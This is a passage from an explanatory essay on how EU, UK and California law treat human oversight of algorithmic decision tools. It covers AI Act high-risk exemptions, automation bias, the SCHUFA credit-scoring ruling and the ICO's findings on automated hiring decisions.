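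The high-risk rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the rules will apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply either way. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and perhaps avoid the new duties for years by leaving its design unchanged, even if that design is flawed.

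### Finished grades and live claims

Two tools in the draft guidelines look for anomalies and leave the decision to a person, but only one of them is exempt.

The exempt tool analyzes how instructors grade over time. Suppose an instructor has always given high grades for an assignment, then gives low grades to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The tool flags the change, and a person investigates and may adjust the grades.

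The other tool looks for irregularities, inaccuracies or signs of fraud in applications for benefits such as sickness pay, and flags some applications for investigation. A case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. This tool closely resembles the one in the benefits example. The European Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

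The grading tool relies on the exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions, which the Commission limits in three ways. First, a person must already have completed the assessment. Second, the tool may compare that assessment with earlier ones, but may not propose a new result using criteria derived from past decisions. Third, nobody may replace the original assessment without a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review, which considers the evidence behind the first decision as well as the tool's finding. The tool should therefore explain the discrepancy instead of only flagging it.

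The benefits tool fails the first of these limits because it flags claims before a caseworker has assessed them. The limit is sensible, given the evidence that people lose fewer correct findings when they judge a case before seeing the software's output.

This protection has two weaknesses. The person who reviews a flagged grade doesn't have to be the teacher who gave it, so the reviewer may see the flag before forming any view of the student's work. The tool can also miss unfair grading that is consistent. If a teacher has always graded one group of students too harshly, this year's grades will match the past pattern and the tool won't flag them.

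The ban on profiling makes the exemption harder to apply. In the Commission's example, a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics is high-risk because it profiles them. But the grading tool also analyses how individual instructors behave over time, and the draft guidelines list "performance at work" among the personal aspects that profiling can evaluate. They don't explain exactly how the two tools differ, so a school has good reason to keep the grading tool's output out of staff appraisals.

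### Adding a person or splitting the software

Under the draft guidelines, requiring a caseworker to approve every cut in payment wouldn't exempt a tool from the high-risk rules, because adding a person doesn't change what the tool is for. High-risk tools must have human oversight anyway. The type and degree of human involvement can help show that a tool does only procedural or preparatory work, or only improves finished work, but it can't exempt a tool that evaluates claims.

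Dividing the software into parts wouldn't help either. Suppose one program matches claims with wage reports, another scores the discrepancies, and a third puts the highest scores at the top of each caseworker's list. The first program might qualify as procedural on its own, but the Commission would assess all three as a single system if their combined output materially influences individual decisions. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence how someone examines a case.

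The exclusion of ranking and "useful" labels fits the argument that a tool can change outcomes by directing attention. It also leads to fine distinctions. A tool that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them to applicants may be exempt. The benefits agency could probably avoid high-risk duties if its software only flagged forms with an empty box for dependants, but probably not if it flagged forms where the number of dependants looks wrong.

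The draft is much more lenient about summaries. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, if the tool only summarises and the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. A tool that summarises a conversation between a handler and an applicant can also be exempt if the handler was present and can check the summary.

The second case is easier to defend, since the handler heard what the applicant said. The first is hard to defend given the three accurate summaries of one benefit claim, each of which pointed to a different decision. Choosing which three facts to include is arguably as much a value judgement as labelling three documents "useful". The condition that the handler must review the reports could solve this, but only if she reads them, and people buy summarising tools mainly to spend less time reading. If the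 final guidelines keep this exemption, it may be the easiest one to misuse.

### Can the law require awareness?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a tool must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, particularly for tools that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

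Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a tool has an override button, but it is harder to check whether the person using it is aware of automation bias. The law also makes the provider mainly responsible for enabling that awareness, although automation bias depends partly on working conditions that the deployer controls, such as how many files a caseworker must finish each week.

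A caseworker might wrongly cut a claimant's payment after a tool flags the case. The vendor could produce the training slides on automation bias, and the caseworker could truthfully say she remembered them, but neither would show whether the flag influenced her decision. An experiment could show that flags increase wrongful cuts across the office, but not which cuts they caused.

Even if an agency could prove awareness, that awareness might do little to prevent automation bias. The medical students who followed false alerts had been told that the alerts were sometimes wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

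The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

For tools that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and border control. Compliance with this rule is easier to check because an inspector can see whether two people signed. But the rule would still give limited protection if both had seen the same persuasive match score first.

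### Does human oversight excuse a flawed tool?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting a tool's errors and correcting its biases. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can point to the caseworker as the safeguard, and when something goes wrong, she is easier to blame than the officials who bought the software.

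Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Human oversight does sometimes work. In Allegheny County, hotline staff declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the faulty software had wrongly labelled as mandatory. Without staff to overrule the software, all of those families could have faced an investigation. The AI Act also requires risk management and documentation for high-risk tools, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. If the Commission keeps its current reading, providers won't be able to avoid those requirements by adding a human reviewer.

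This reply is a stronger argument against abolishing human oversight than against Green's proposal that agencies test it. An agency without the Allegheny staff's records and experience might get very different results. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many of the tool's errors they catch, so Green's criticism seems right on that point. However, testing would delay any benefits from the tool. If the tool finds underpayments, some claimants would go without money they're owed during the testing.

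### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a tool whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) treats meaningful human involvement as the dividing line and cites an €825 million fine against Uber as an example of what can be at stake.

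SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it couldn't break this rule because it only supplied scores and its clients made the decisions. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She wanted to know how it had calculated her score, but SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and kept the details secret.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from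 a bank that didn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

The ruling brings the law closer to the economists' idea of real authority, because its test depends on more than who formally decides. It sets no rate of agreement above which a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. In the earlier benefits example, caseworkers acted on 172 of the 400 flags (43%), far less often than the banks followed low scores. An office that cut payments after 390 of its 400 flags would be much closer to the banks. But as with override rates, a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove strong reliance.

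The judgment concerned credit and contracts, so applying it to benefits would need further argument. It is even less clear how the judgment would apply to an unflagged claim that the agency pays without anyone reading it, since the claimant has received what she asked for.

### Green, amber and red candidates

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined how this problem arises in hiring. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed British law so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also made automated decisions easier to use. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), describes the rules as moving from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

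The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most thought their tools only supported decisions.

A chapter of that report, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, gives the example of a tool that marks each job candidate green, amber or red. The hiring manager can also read the candidates' answers. She is trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button for each.

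The same hiring round can therefore include both kinds of decision, and an average review time could hide this. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of 40 green candidates and three seconds on each of 200 red ones. Her average is about 1.7 minutes per candidate, which might look like a quick but genuine review, although five out of six candidates got almost no review.

The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, answers and CV would meet this standard. Choosing the tool's weights would not be enough, because that happens long before anyone considers a particular candidate. The ICO's test is stricter than having the power to override the tool, which the manager in the example always had.

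Employers can either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards, which include letting candidates contest the result. Many will find the second option less work, since reading every application defeats much of the purpose of ranking them. But a candidate has little reason to contest a decision if she thinks a person read her application. The ICO also found that employers need to be more open about automation.

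The finding is good evidence that the problem exists among large users of these tools, but it doesn't reliably show how common the problem is. The report is not an audit and doesn't count how many of the employers broke the rules. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be unusual, perhaps because they are more confident that they comply.

British guidance is still developing. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) said the ICO's statutory code of practice was due in November. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027.

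### Who may refuse medical care?

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

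The rule has an advantage over a general duty to be aware of bias because it specifies who must decide and what they must consider. Software may help to approve a treatment quickly, but only a qualified person may refuse one. This difference makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment usually harms a patient more than wrongly approving it harms an insurer.

But it doesn't guarantee a careful review. A doctor who signed 400 refusals in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. Records of her working time could raise suspicion, but a slower doctor might still be accepting the tool's conclusions without checking them.

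A benefits agency could adopt a similar rule and require a caseworker to assess the evidence before cutting any payment. This might protect some people whose correct claims the tool wrongly flags. It would not help the 50 underpaid claimants whom tool A misses, because the agency is not cutting their payments.
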